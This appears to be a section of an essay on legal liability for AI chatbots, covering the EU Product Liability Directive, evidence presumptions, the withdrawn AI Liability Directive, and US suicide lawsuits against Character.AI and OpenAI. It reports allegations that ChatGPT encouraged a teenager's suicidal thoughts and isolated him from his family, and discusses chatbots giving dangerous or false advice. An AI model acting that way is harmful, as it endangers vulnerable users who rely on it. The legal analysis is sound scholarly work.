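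Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For injuries, this largely closes the responsibility gap that worries some philosophers. A manufacturer also can't make a dangerous product legally safe just by listing its dangers.

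In the battery case, the rules on evidence would work roughly as follows:

1. The customer gives the court enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the chat and a medical report.
2. At the customer's request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
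3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It does the same if the customer shows that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
4. If the company discloses the evidence but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
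5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

One example of such complexity in the preamble is a causal link that depends on "the inner workings of an AI system". The customer does not have to explain those workings, or even how they make the link harder to prove. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a defect in the chatbot caused the burn. In a country whose courts normally require a high degree of probability, the customer would ordinarily lose, but with the presumption would probably win unless the company could rebut it. However, the directive does not put a number on "likely", and judges decide case by case whether proof is excessively difficult.

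A missing log can also count against the company. If the law requires a product to log its operation and it cannot, the court should presume the product is defective.

### Defences under the directive

A company can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Some countries may exclude this defence. The company must show that nobody could have discovered the defect, and being unable to explain it is not enough. An AI developer might argue that nobody could have found a fault hidden among billions of weights, but it could hardly argue this if 1,000 test questions about batteries would have exposed the dangerous advice.

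The other difficulty is that the directive counts software, but not information, as a product. The CJEU made a similar distinction under the old directive in 2021, in a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The phone company could argue that its chatbot's reply about the battery was also only information.

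The customer has a good counterargument, because a newspaper prints what somebody wrote, whereas the chatbot's software composed the reply. The directive's preamble also recognises that software can cause damage through its execution, and it would be odd for the directive to cover AI systems but exclude their main output. Courts will still have to decide how far it covers chatbots' replies.

### Why the directive does not cover the fee

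The directive provides compensation only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The preamble excludes "pure economic loss", meaning financial loss that does not result from any of these kinds of damage. If the burned customer missed a week's work, the directive would cover the lost wages because they resulted from the injury, but it would not cover the application fee, which was a purely financial loss.

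The directive's standard is also safety, not performance. A chatbot that gets fees wrong is bad at customer service, but it isn't unsafe in this sense. The directive doesn't help the customer whose contract the company refused either, even if the scoring program discriminated against people from certain addresses, because discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

Some American law has a similar limit. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a Mondaq article written from the defendants' side, describes a federal ruling in New York that dismissed claims about addictive platforms. The court held that product liability under New York law required physical injury.

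This leaves the customer with contract, consumer and negligence law, which the directive does not replace. That is little hardship here, because the directive's evidence rules are for facts that are hard to prove, and the customer can prove the false promise with a screenshot and the loss with a receipt.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims, including some that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty caused the system's output, if the claimant proved the breach and it was reasonably likely to have influenced that output.

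In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. The withdrawal matters more for the refused contract than for the fee. An applicant who suspected the scoring network of discrimination could have used the proposal to get evidence and to link the company's fault to the score. Applicants must now rely on national rules of evidence and whatever they can learn through their rights to an explanation.

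### American lawsuits over self-harm

The most serious claims against chatbot companies in the United States come from families who say a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used the companion chatbot Character.AI. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

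In May 2025 the judge allowed most of these claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations, and she declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. In the *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The complaint relies on records that people can read, which shows how claimants can build a case without explaining the model's computation.

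Some of these records come from OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the complaint states that the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The Raines allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it had software that blocked requests for copyrighted text. The flags support their claim that the company could have detected the danger. But the same system allegedly gave their son's last photograph a self-harm risk of 0%, which suggests that it missed some of the clearest signs.

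Other records show what OpenAI wanted its model to do. The Raines say its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm until May 2024. Under new guidelines, it was then supposed to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not change or quit the conversation, but also not encourage self-harm. The family's lawyers argue that these instructions contradicted each other. The guidelines are evidence of a choice people made, which a jury can judge as it would the design of a car.

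The complaint also cites OpenAI's published test results. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on one self-harm measure in single-prompt tests. In tests with several rounds of conversation, it scored 73.5%, failing about one time in four. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". The figures help to show that the model was less safe in the long conversations people actually had with it, although the two tests may have differed in difficulty. They do not show what OpenAI knew when it released the model, because it published the lower score more than a year later.

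OpenAI mainly disputes causation. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts several years before he started using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI (2025) also said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and the company gave the transcripts to the court under seal.

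Explaining the model would settle only part of this dispute. Researchers might be able to show that the new guidelines changed its replies, for example by running the same conversations on versions trained before and after the change. But a jury would still have to decide whether Adam would have lived if the replies had been different, which can't be determined from the network. The jury would have to rely on his messages, his history and the testimony of people who knew him.

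### Where the OpenAI cases stand

In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine with 11 other suits over the Raines' objection (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026) and paused all of them until a judge could take over the group. By July there were about two dozen suits, lawyers for the families expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 suits.

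A central dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The families reply that the company made design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, and that these are product defects. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company had been careless. The new EU directive avoids most of this argument by treating software as a product even when a company supplies it as a service.

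Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and many of their accusations echo earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Strict liability

A general rule of strict liability would make companies pay for harm their AI systems cause, even if no one can prove they were careless. Supporters argue that carelessness is especially hard to prove when a system is opaque. They add that the company chose to use the system, profits from it and can spread the cost of mistakes across all its customers.

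A strict liability rule that covered financial loss would change the phone company's incentives. Suppose its chatbot misinforms 1,000 customers a year about the fee, and 400 of them each pay €20 they would otherwise have kept, for a total loss of €8,000. Under negligence law, the customers bear that loss if the company has taken reasonable care. Under the strict rule, the company would have to pay, so it would save money by having staff write a fixed sentence about the fee if that cost less than €8,000 a year. Courts also wouldn't have to decide how much testing was reasonable.

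Opponents of strict liability argue that companies would pay for mistakes that no amount of care could have prevented, and might withdraw useful chatbots. A chatbot that helps thousands of people understand their medical letters earns its provider little from each person, but a single serious injury could be very expensive. Large developers could insure themselves or absorb the cost more easily than small ones. The EU's directive, a form of strict liability, makes some allowance for this. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it lets business customers agree not to pass compensation claims on to small software makers.

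Under strict liability, claimants must also still prove causation. OpenAI could make the same argument about Adam Raine's history. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where the harm follows directly from the answer, as with the fee, and the company can cheaply prevent it. It is weaker where there are many other causes, because claimants would still have to prove causation, the hardest part of their lawsuit.

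### What an explanation still adds

Opacity used to be mainly a problem for the claimant, but the EU directive makes it partly a problem for the manufacturer, so a company that can explain its chatbot has an advantage in court. If the judge presumes that a defect caused the burn, the phone company has to rebut the presumption, for example by showing from the log that the fire started before the chatbot replied, or by proving that the customer had punctured the battery. If its only defence is that nobody knows why the model wrote what it did, the presumption stands.

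Buijsman argues that explanations also help to prevent the next mistake. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which it could do once it knew which sentence was wrong. Paying $812.02 to one passenger would not have corrected the answer for anyone else. With a language model, a company that has found the wrong sentence still has to find out what to correct.

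The cause matters most when companies divide the loss. Under the directive, the burned customer could claim full compensation from either the phone company or the developer if both were liable, and no contract term could take that right away. Whichever company paid could then try to recover money from the other. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the phone company's design of its chatbot.

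The two companies could test this by asking the model the same 1,000 battery questions with and without the phone company's system prompt. If the model gave dangerous advice 40 times with the prompt and twice without it, the prompt would be the likely cause, and the phone company should bear most of the loss. If it gave dangerous advice about 40 times either way, the fault would probably lie with the model. Either result would be useful evidence for dividing the loss, even though it wouldn't explain how the model computed any single reply.

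How the phone company and the developer divide liability for the refund message would depend mostly on their contract, which might limit what the developer has to pay. Meanwhile, the customer would be entitled to the fee from the phone company, which made the promise and kept the money.
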